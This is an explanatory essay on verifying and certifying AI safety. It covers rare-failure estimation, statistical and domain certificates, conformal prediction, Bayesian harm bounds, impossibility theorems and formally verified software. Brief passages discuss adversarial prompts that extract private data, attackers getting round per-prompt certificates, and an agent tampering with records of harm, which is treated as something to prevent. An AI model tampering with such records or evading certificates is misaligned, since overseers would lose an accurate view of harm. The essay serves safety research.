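Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by sampling from a distribution in which the failure is more common, then reweighting the results. Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, which they create by adding a vector to its internal activations. If the original model gives a failing response with probability one in a million and the unsafe version gives it with probability one in a hundred, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. They could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

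The result is an estimate, not a bound. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can cause, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the samples will reveal this. The comparison with ordinary sampling used 10,000 answers per request, too few to confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

Another approach splits a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to study prompts that make a model write far too much. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a response above some length, and one in ten of those exceeds a greater length. After four such steps, the probability is one in 10,000, but no single step requires observing an event rarer than one in ten. After each step, the researchers generate new prompts by slightly changing the ones that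 passed it. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their weights.

Those probabilities depend on both the model and the source of prompts. The prompts here were strings of tokens that the researchers generated from random numbers with the help of another model. Eshra and colleagues found that a different source can give substantially different probabilities, and they say the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. This matters less for comparing models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which also concentrates sampling on likely failures, found that the failure rates of models with more than 99.9% accuracy still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

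In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define low-probability estimation as the problem of estimating how likely a model is to produce a certain kind of output, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. They tested methods for estimating how likely a small transformer is to output a particular token. One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token. The other fits a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolates it. The search methods did better, and both groups did better than plain sampling.

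*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, searching often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The best extrapolation method splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines the parts freely, so 10,000 real examples yield 100 million artificial ones. But it wrongly treats the two parts as independent, and it tends to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but the overestimating method can be the better choice if missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. All these results come from transformers with one to four layers.

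That extrapolation method is a simple case of what ARC calls a heuristic argument, which treats quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection, and the estimate is then revised. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example with two redundant components. If each fails once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. If both learned from the same pictures and miss the same pedestrians, the true figure could be close to one in 1,000. A proof has to rule out that connection, while a heuristic argument assumes there is none until there is evidence for it. Heuristic arguments are therefore possible where proofs are hopeless, as with the many small leftover terms in compact proofs. But a new observation can overturn them, and an untrusted prover could fail to mention a connection.

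### Certificates for language models

A certificate combines a probabilistic specification with evidence that the model meets it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such specifications. In one example, the program contains a graph that links harmful questions of similar meaning. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, and the specification limits the probability that the model gives at least one harmful answer during it. The software samples many independent conversations, counts the failures and calculates a confidence interval for that probability.

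A bound on probability can also show that a model fails often. With 95% confidence, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given a prompt drawn from a distribution of adversarial prompts. Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave unsafe or incorrect driving advice for right turns in the rain with at least 90% probability. Showing that a failure rate is high takes few samples, but showing that it is below one in a million takes millions.

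Such a certificate holds for the stated distribution, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts from it. A random string of 16 letters and digits matches the maintenance password in the login routine with a probability of about 2 in 10²⁹, but somebody who knows the password gets in every time. Even without an attacker, Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

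Long conversations weaken a certificate further. If each answer is safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that 100 answers are all safe is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by sorting the turns of a conversation into types and bounding each type separately.

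Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certificates the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments. For at least one narrower claim, researchers have done better. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give a bound that holds for every possible prompt, including an attacker's. A large model L proposes a response y to the prompt x. A small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted topic, then calculates how likely y is without seeing the prompt. The system releases y only if

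L(y | x) ≤ cᴺ × G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in y and c is a limit that the developer chooses. If y fails this test, the system never gives it in answer to x. If y passes, its probability is at most the right-hand side, which doesn't contain x. An attacker can change the prompt but not the bound.

Suppose c is 10 and y has 20 tokens. If y is off-topic and G gives each token a probability of about 1/100, the bound is about 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If y is on-topic and each token gets 1/5, the bound is above 1, so it restricts nothing.

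In tests on Shakespeare, computer news and medical questions, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of off-topic samples, at a setting that wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples. Stricter certificates lowered the medical system's score on a standard test, from 73.4% to 66.7% when every sampled off-topic response had to have a bound below 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

The bound applies to each response separately. If there are 10²⁰ ways to write forbidden advice in 20 tokens, and each has a bound of 10⁻²⁰, the bound on the probability of giving any of them is 1. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with 10 requests a second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to give a forbidden response no more than roughly once a year. That bound is enough for one particular response, but a thousand different forbidden responses, each at that limit, could together occur about 315 times a year.

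Using a guide that does not see the prompt also has a drawback. A tax adviser system might correctly answer "once a year" when asked how often a report is due, but give the same answer when asked how often to shower.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores, even poor ones, into a guarantee with a chosen error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used it to remove unreliable claims from a model's answers. The method works roughly as follows:

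1. Software splits each of 99 sample answers into separate claims and gives every claim a confidence score.
2. People check the claims. For each answer, the developer records the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false ones.
3. The developer sorts the 99 thresholds from low to high and takes the 90th.
4. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold.

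A new answer also has a lowest sufficient threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, that threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is therefore no higher than the 90th with probability at least 90%, in which case no false claim remains in the answer. The argument doesn't depend on how the language model works.

An answer with every claim deleted also meets the guarantee, like the empty list in the sorting example. The theorem therefore still holds when the scores are bad, but the answers become short. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the scores and the labels as the bottleneck for open-ended text. The 90% is an average over all questions. If a tenth of them are about drug doses, every answer about doses could contain a false claim without violating the guarantee.

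*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calculates that a system that is wrong on a share μ of questions must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them to reach a target error rate of α on the rest. A system that is wrong 20% of the time must decline at least 15.8% of questions to reach a 5% target, even if it declines only questions it would have got wrong. When the researchers moved calibrated systems to a different dataset, 14 of 16 missed their target. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that storing the model's parameters with fewer bits, or changing how randomly it picks tokens, can break the calibration even when the questions stay the same.

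Some versions make no assumption about the distribution that questions come from. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls the average loss over a long run by making the system more cautious after a loss and less cautious after a success. This suits mistakes that are frequent, small and visible, but a limit on the long-run average doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe.

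### The most cautious plausible theory

For an action that nobody has tried before, there may be no trials to count. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start instead from a list of theories about the world, one of which is true. Each theory predicts how likely the action is to cause harm, and has a weight that rises or falls with how well it fits the data. Suppose there are three:

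| Theory | Weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is 1.1%, which is far too low if C is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote can be wrong, but the most pessimistic member's prediction is never below the true probability.

To exclude absurd theories, the method ranks theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. The bound is the highest prediction among the theories kept. With α = 5%, the method keeps A and B, and the bound is 5%. With α = 0.5%, it also keeps C, and the bound is 60%.

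The theorem holds even when the data are not independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is valid at every step if α is less than δ times the weight the true theory had before any data arrived. If that weight was one in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.005%, so a great many pessimistic theories remain. For independent data, a less cautious rule is eventually enough, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data that takes.

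Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. With a low α, the system rejected almost every action, so it rarely exploded and earned little. With a high α, it exploded often. At values in between, it did about as well as a system that used the weighted average. The experiment used at most 1,024 theories, one of which was always true. Outside the experiment, the true theory may be missing from the list, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

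The method does handle the danger of tampering with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well. A low enough α keeps both theories, so if tampering counts as harm, the method gives grounds for avoiding it before it has ever happened.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to specify harm. They suggest treating an ambiguous word as another uncertainty, with weights on its possible meanings. This could help with imprecise words, because more examples can show what somebody meant, but it can't settle a dispute about values like the one over COMPAS.

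### Sets of probabilities

The weights may be hard to defend. When nobody has good grounds for any particular probability, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. One can then use a set of probabilities and require the specification to hold for every one, an approach called imprecise probability.

In the model-checking example, suppose engineers know only that the chance of a bad step is between 0.05% and 0.2%, and the chance of finishing is between 5% and 10%. The probability of reaching a bad state is then at least 0.0005/0.1005, or about 0.5%, and at most 0.002/0.052, or about 3.8%. These bounds prove the claim "at most 5%" but neither prove nor refute the claim "at most 1%".

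The difficulty is then justifying the limits of the set. Somebody has to defend 0.2% as an upper limit, but doesn't have to defend a single best guess. If nobody can defend an upper limit below 100%, the bound becomes 100%. The extreme case is the sound overapproximation in guaranteed safe AI, which lists the possible next states without assigning them probabilities.

### Harm relative to doing nothing

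In the 2026 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann plans for models with both ordinary and Knightian uncertainty, and for specifications in probabilistic temporal logic. Her example specification, the one from the hospital ward, limits the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

Suppose an AI system wants to reroute power during a storm. The probability of a blackout is 4% if it does nothing and 3% if it acts, and the specification sets a limit of 1%. Whether the action is acceptable depends on how one reads the sentence:

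| What the limit applies to | Value | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of a blackout if the system acts | 3% | No |
| The increase in that probability compared with doing nothing | −1 percentage point | Yes |
| The probability of a blackout that would not have happened otherwise | Between 0 and 3% | Unknown |

The words "relative to" exclude the first reading but fit the other two. As with the two medical treatments, the overall rates don't determine the value under the last reading, the counterfactual one, because rerouting might cause none of the remaining blackouts or all of them.

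A world model can supply the missing figure. The verifier runs each simulated storm twice with the same random numbers, once with the action and once without, and counts the storms that lead to a blackout only with the action. But records of past storms can't confirm that figure, so people have to trust the model.

The baseline is also hard to choose. If the AI system already runs the grid, "doing nothing" may mean that nobody balances supply and demand, which makes a blackout almost certain. An action with a 50% chance of a blackout is a large improvement on that baseline, so it passes easily. The previous controller's behavior might be a better baseline, but then the specification needs a model of that controller.

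Somebody also has to choose the limit. Ammann treats acceptable risk as a question for the people affected, and wants processes in which they can deliberate about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that society set limits on how many harmful events of each size may happen per year. A verifier that checks one action at a time has to convert such a limit into a limit per action. If a system takes 10,000 actions a day and the yearly probability that it causes a blackout must stay below 1%, dividing that risk equally allows each action a probability of about 3 in a billion. Checking that by trials alone would take about a billion trials without a blackout, or roughly 300 years of operation.

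## What do the impossibility theorems rule out, and what has been proved anyway?

A claim as exact as "The probability of a blackout is at most 3 in a billion" may still be impossible to prove. Since 2025, several papers have used classical theorems about computation to argue that nobody will ever be able to certify an AI system as safe.

### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is behavioural if it depends only on what the program does, not on how it is written. "Never deletes a file" is behavioural, while "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that every behavioural property is undecidable, unless all programs have it or none do. This means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

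The proof builds on the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm H could always tell whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G loops forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops otherwise. When G is given its own text, H's output about it is wrong, so H can't exist.

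Suppose an algorithm D could tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file. Given a program M and an input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w without letting it touch any files, then deletes a file if M stops. The new program deletes a file if and only if M stops on w. Applying D to it would solve the halting problem, so D can't exist either.

The same construction works for other behavioural properties. A program that runs forever and does nothing either has the property or lacks it. If it lacks the property, we can replace the deletion with the behaviour of a program that has it, and the new program will have the property if and only if M stops. If the do-nothing program has the property, the same argument works using a program that lacks it.

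Rice's theorem rules out a single method that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. Dropping any one of these three requirements makes the task possible. seL4's developers proved properties of one program, and a checker that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. The theorem also does not rule out checking a proof that somebody else has found.

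A real computer has limited memory, so in principle one could run a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states.

### Why networks are hard to verify

An ordinary image classifier has no loops and always stops after a fixed number of operations, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Proofs about it are still difficult because there are so many cases. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a number z and output max(0, z), so each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and a solver can quickly find out whether any input that turns on exactly those neurons violates a linear specification. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons in each ACAS Xu network.

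In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. They showed this by turning logic puzzles of a kind called 3-SAT into networks. The condition "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", where each x is 0 or 1, becomes

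1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and otherwise 0. The network adds up such terms, and the total equals the number of conditions only if the input solves the puzzle. Extra neurons exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A verifier that worked fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast. This would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

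NP-completeness describes the worst case. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026 still settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, because many neurons are always on or always off within a limited range of inputs, so a tool can discard large groups of combinations of neuron states at once. Barrett was not discouraged, and according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*, he now co-runs &Truth, a startup whose goal is to use AI to verify the world's software.

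### A gatekeeper for programs

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper relies on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The rules never change, and the programs may use unlimited time and memory. The results for three rules are:

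| Rule | Does every violation have checkable evidence? | Does every compliant program have checkable evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program until it performs the forbidden operation provides evidence of a violation. Violations of the second rule are harder to detect this way. If the program has published three lines when run with one secret and two when run with the other, it may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slow to publish its third line.

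For any gatekeeper that never accepts false evidence, one can construct a safe program that it will never approve. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and perform the operation, which would make the evidence false. So no such evidence exists, and the program searches forever without performing the forbidden operation.

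The argument is valid, and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that its ingredients are classical. But the abstract's claim that "no safe program can be cleared for good" is too strong, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to clear. The theorem only rules out clearing every safe program, and rejecting a program whose only purpose is to defeat the gatekeeper does little harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction came from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

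A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for about as long as the limit on some programs.

### Three properties of a perfect verifier

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three: soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it certifies every aligned one) and tractability (it runs efficiently even on large systems). An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but may take far too long. A program that always prints "aligned" is complete and fast but not sound, because it also certifies misaligned systems.

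Agarwal's first theorem combines the results of Katz and Rice to rule out a verifier with all three properties. For ReLU networks, the theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, but it needs no such assumption for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that today's language models are not such systems, because their context and precision are limited. The theorem holds for the linear specifications that Katz studied, which is enough to rule out the verifier, but it doesn't show that every property of a network is hard to check.

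The second theorem is supposed to hold even if P = NP, on the grounds that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it is greater than θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests no input there can't tell them apart.

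But the verifier chooses its own tests, and a single test at 0.05 distinguishes the two classifiers. A verifier with the system's parameters can also read θ directly. The second theorem therefore fails as stated. A weaker version is true for outsiders who can only send inputs to a complicated model, because the bad behaviour may depend on one input that they never try, like the maintenance password in the login routine.

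### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that five independent mathematical results rule out safe AI based on machine learning. The result about computation is partly right. Given a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, we can build a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. Recognising such formulas is coNP-complete, so a fast general method for doing it would again prove P = NP.

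Yao extends this to systems that may fail on a small share of inputs, provided that the share is below 2^(−m), which is about one in a billion for m = 30 and one in 10³⁰ for m = 100. Because this threshold falls as m grows, the proof does not cover a failure rate of one in a billion for complex systems. Yao expects society to demand that rate, but writes incorrectly that it lies in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. If the inputs are random, about three billion trials without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, by the rule of three.

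Yao also states that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially, which doesn't follow from coNP-completeness. Such statements usually relied on an extra assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. The theorems described here don't depend on the hypothesis and are unaffected, but Yao's statement has lost its most natural justification. P ≠ NP, which Agarwal assumes, is still an open problem.

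Yao also concludes that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that randomly chosen parameters have no chance of producing one. The proof relies on the fact that changing the parameters of a network with a safety margin of at least ε can push the margin below ε. But if the margin is larger than ε, a small enough change can't do this. Networks with sufficiently similar parameters are then safe too, and their parameters fill a region of positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a failure probability below 1%.

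Two further arguments make the same mistake. The argument that training will almost never reach a safe network rests on the assumption, made without justification, that the set of safe networks is too small for training to reach. The other, about how much data is needed to make a network safe, rests on the assumption that a safe network has zero probability before training.

### Complexity and compliance

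*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) starts from a different classical result. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a record x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A list of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because hardly any such list has a shorter description. Let x describe a situation, an AI system's action and a formal policy, and let P(x) mean that the action complies with the policy.

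Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, a sound proof system can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print its x. The program only has to contain a description of the proof system and the number n, so x would have low complexity, contradicting the proved statement.

This is correct, but Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity, which doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the record x contains a long, noisy camera recording and a speed of 40 km/h. Anyone can prove compliance by reading the speed. Only the other half of the statement, that no short program prints the recording, cannot be proved.

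Hasan recommends that each action come with its own proof of compliance. The design is sensible, but the conclusion, if true, would also rule out some of these proofs, because a fixed checker has to accept them.

### What the theorems take as given

All four papers begin with a property that is already formal:

| Paper | What stands in for "safe" or "aligned" |
|---|---|
| Pérez-Acle | The program never performs an operation called BAD |
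| Agarwal | A mathematical function gives the system a high enough alignment score |
| Yao | A function that measures the harm of each output is always 0 |
| Hasan | The action satisfies a formal policy |

The theorems apply only after somebody has decided which operation is BAD and how to measure harm. They limit what people can prove about a specification but have no bearing on whether anyone can write one that captures "safe". With an imaginary machine that solved the halting problem, the gatekeeper could determine whether a program ever performs the forbidden operation, but people would still have to decide what to forbid and how to settle the dispute over COMPAS.

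The two difficulties can occur separately. "This program never stops" is an exact statement, but no algorithm can decide it for every program. Most people can tell in a second whether a picture shows a car, even though "this picture shows a car" has no exact statement. Rice's theorem is therefore not evidence that safety can't be formalised, and safety would still need to be formalised however powerful the prover was.

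Yao offers one argument about specification, the "Enumeration Paradox". Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, but that they would need the complete list to produce the training examples that make a system safe. The second claim is wrong, because people can label photographs of cars without being able to state the rule they use. Such labels don't settle how to classify new cases, but an incomplete set of examples is not a logical contradiction.

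### Designing systems for verification

The usual reply to Rice's theorem is that it concerns every possible program, while engineers can choose which programs to write. Omohundro makes the same point about provably safe AI. Programmers who want a proof don't write a program whose safety depends on an unsolved problem in number theory. They avoid loops whose termination is hard to predict, keep the program's parts separate, and write down what each part requires and guarantees.

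The Linux kernel contains a checker of this kind. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, that run with high privileges, but only after the checker has followed the possible paths through the code. The checker rejects a program if it can't establish that the program stops and stays within its permitted memory. It therefore rejects some safe programs, and programmers sometimes have to rewrite correct code until the checker accepts it.

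The checker is also part of the trusted base. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found a previously unknown bug in the checker.

Designing for verification sacrifices more performance in learned systems. Nobody chooses a network's individual parameters, so designing it for verification means changing how it learns. The CIFAR-10 classifier in VNN-COMP that was trained to be provably robust at 8/255 classified only 57% of pictures correctly, while ordinary classifiers exceed 95%. For chatbots, nobody knows a design that permits such proofs and keeps the abilities people want. Designing for verification works best for the ordinary software around a model, such as the gatekeeper that checks its actions.

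Even there, most existing software was written without proofs in mind. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this by making proofs far easier to produce. He would rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handwritten code.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is about 1.5 million lines per library, compared with 200,000 for the first proof of seL4.

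The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to find crashes. Each library has fuzz tests, short pieces of code that pass a string of bytes to a particular function. Even if a test accepts only strings of 100 bytes, there are about 10²⁴¹ of them, so no fuzzer can try them all.

Claude turned these tests into specifications, as RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") explains. In outline, each specification has the form:

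For every input d that meets the stated conditions, running the test on d does not cause a crash.

The proof covers every d, while a fuzzer checks this claim for one d at a time. Nobody had to define "safe" from scratch, because the people who wrote the tests had already decided which functions to call, in what order and with what settings, and a crash is an event inside the machine. Claude proved such claims for 239 entry points, the functions through which data enters a library, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs.

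The proofs are about compiled machine code. They assume a single-threaded RISC-V program, with all its libraries built into one file, running in a model of Linux.

When a proof failed because the code was wrong, Claude fixed the code and proved the new version. RBC-Ukraine lists several bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. In a decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero and make the program write outside its permitted memory.

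A reader could easily take "formally verified" on a library's website to mean more than this. Most laptops and servers have x86 or Arm processors, and the machine code they run is not the code in the proof. A developer may call functions other than the 239, or call the same ones from several threads. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stresses that verified software is not free of errors and that each guarantee covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions.

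Bugs can also remain in anything a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which runs Lean programs and wasn't covered by the proof.

The largest gap is between "does not crash" and "works". A decompression function that always returns an empty file never crashes, much as the empty list is always in order. More realistic faults of this kind are logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, such as "decompressing a compressed file gives back the original". Help Net Security describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs in four projects, with and without a statement of the rule that each bug breaks:

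| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Attempting an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

The informal proofs found 8 of the 21 bugs without the rule and all 21 with it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, because the researchers supplied exactly those that the bugs break, which also directed the model to the right places. Still, the code and the model were the same in both cases, and the model had mostly lacked a statement of what the program should do. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the bugs by reviewing the code alone, so models are getting better at working out the rule. Some models may have memorised bugs from their training data. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked.

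### One reply from one model

A claim about a language model also becomes much easier to prove if it covers only a single run. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with several partners, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Such a proof lets customers detect a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, and lets outside evaluators confirm that the public gets the model they tested.

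Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computation per processor as running the model.

The project's Lean proofs establish that one of its two verifiers accepts only statements that the theorem covers. But the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team doesn't promise that all three agree, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. The system can prove that a reply came from a particular model, but not that the reply is true or harmless.

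### Policies as logical rules

Organisations have many rules that are already close to logic. Amazon's cloud division sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a written policy into variables and logical rules and then compares a chatbot's answers with them. Take a company handbook with the sentence "Full-time employees can take parental leave after 12 months". The tool might produce this rule:

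If full_time is true and months_employed ≥ 12, then eligible is true.

When an employee asks the chatbot about leave, a language model translates the question and the answer into values for these variables. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or does neither. Such rules use only true-or-false variables and simple arithmetic, so this check is decidable, and the solver is fast for a typical handbook.

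Suppose the chatbot tells a part-time employee that she is eligible. The rule above neither confirms nor contradicts this, because it covers only full-time employees. If the rule used "if and only if", the solver would reject the answer. The handbook's sentence doesn't settle which version is right, so somebody at the company has to decide. The result also depends on whether both translations are faithful and whether the employee has described her job correctly.

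A company handbook is easier to formalise than "harmful" because the company has the authority to define the handbook's terms. For example, it can define "full-time" as at least 35 hours a week. The check can then show that an answer agrees with the policy, but not that the policy is fair or legal.

### Safety cases

Engineers who have to show that a nuclear plant or a railway signalling system is safe usually write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A proof can be the evidence for one of these smaller claims.

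Suppose a website uses one of the verified image decoders and wants to show that nobody can take over its server by uploading a picture. Part of the safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The decoder never writes outside its permitted memory | A machine-checked proof |
| The server runs the same machine code that the proof covers | A comparison of the two files |
| No picture is larger than the proof assumes | A limit in the server's settings, with a test |
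| The processor and operating system behave like the model | Tests and years of use |
| Other software on the server handles the picture safely | Review and fuzzing |

A proof checker can settle only the first row. The argument that the five claims together support the main claim is informal, and so is the judgement that no sixth claim is missing.

If reviewers are 95% confident in each of the last four claims, and their doubts are independent, they can be at most 0.95⁴, or about 81%, confident in all five. Replacing a decoder they trusted at 90% with a proved one raises the figure from 73% to 81%. After that, more work on the proof won't raise it further, and the reviewers should look at the other rows.

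Safety cases can also fail as arguments. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people preparing it had assumed all along that the Nimrod was safe.

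## Can an AI write the specification?

Claude's proofs about 123 libraries started from tests that people had already written. For most of what software should do, nobody has written anything so exact, so an AI system has to work out the rule before it can prove anything, which can be hard. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 found far more of the 21 known logic bugs when the researchers supplied the rules than when it had to infer them from the code.

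According to Help Net Security, the model saw the faulty code but not the fix, and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs made the faulty and corrected versions behave differently. The test is objective, but a success doesn't show that the model understood the rule, because an input can trigger a bug by luck. A failure is also ambiguous, since the model may have missed the rule, or known it and overlooked the place where the code breaks it. The task also didn't include writing a formal statement.

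Two other results suggest that models often infer rules correctly. The runs turned up 316 bugs outside the original 21, all in old versions of the software, and the maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them. In those cases, at least, the rules the model inferred matched the developers'. Newer models are also much better at inferring rules. Reviewing only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

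### Four wrong specifications for one program

The specification of a program usually has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs the program has to handle, and the postcondition defines which outputs are acceptable. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use the example of a program that receives a sorted list and a number, and returns the first position of the number in the list, or −1 if it isn't there. Positions count from 0. Each of these specifications is wrong:

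| Mistake | A case it gets wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires every number to be larger than the one before | Excludes the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeats |
| The precondition checks only the length of the list | Admits the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 | A correct binary search fails |
| The postcondition requires a position in the list | Excludes −1 when the number is missing | Every program fails |
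| The postcondition accepts any position of the number | Accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A wrong program passes |

The second and third mistakes make the specification too strong, so the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that didn't exclude zero. The first and last make it too weak, so the user gets a valid proof of less than she asked for, with no failure to reveal the mistake.

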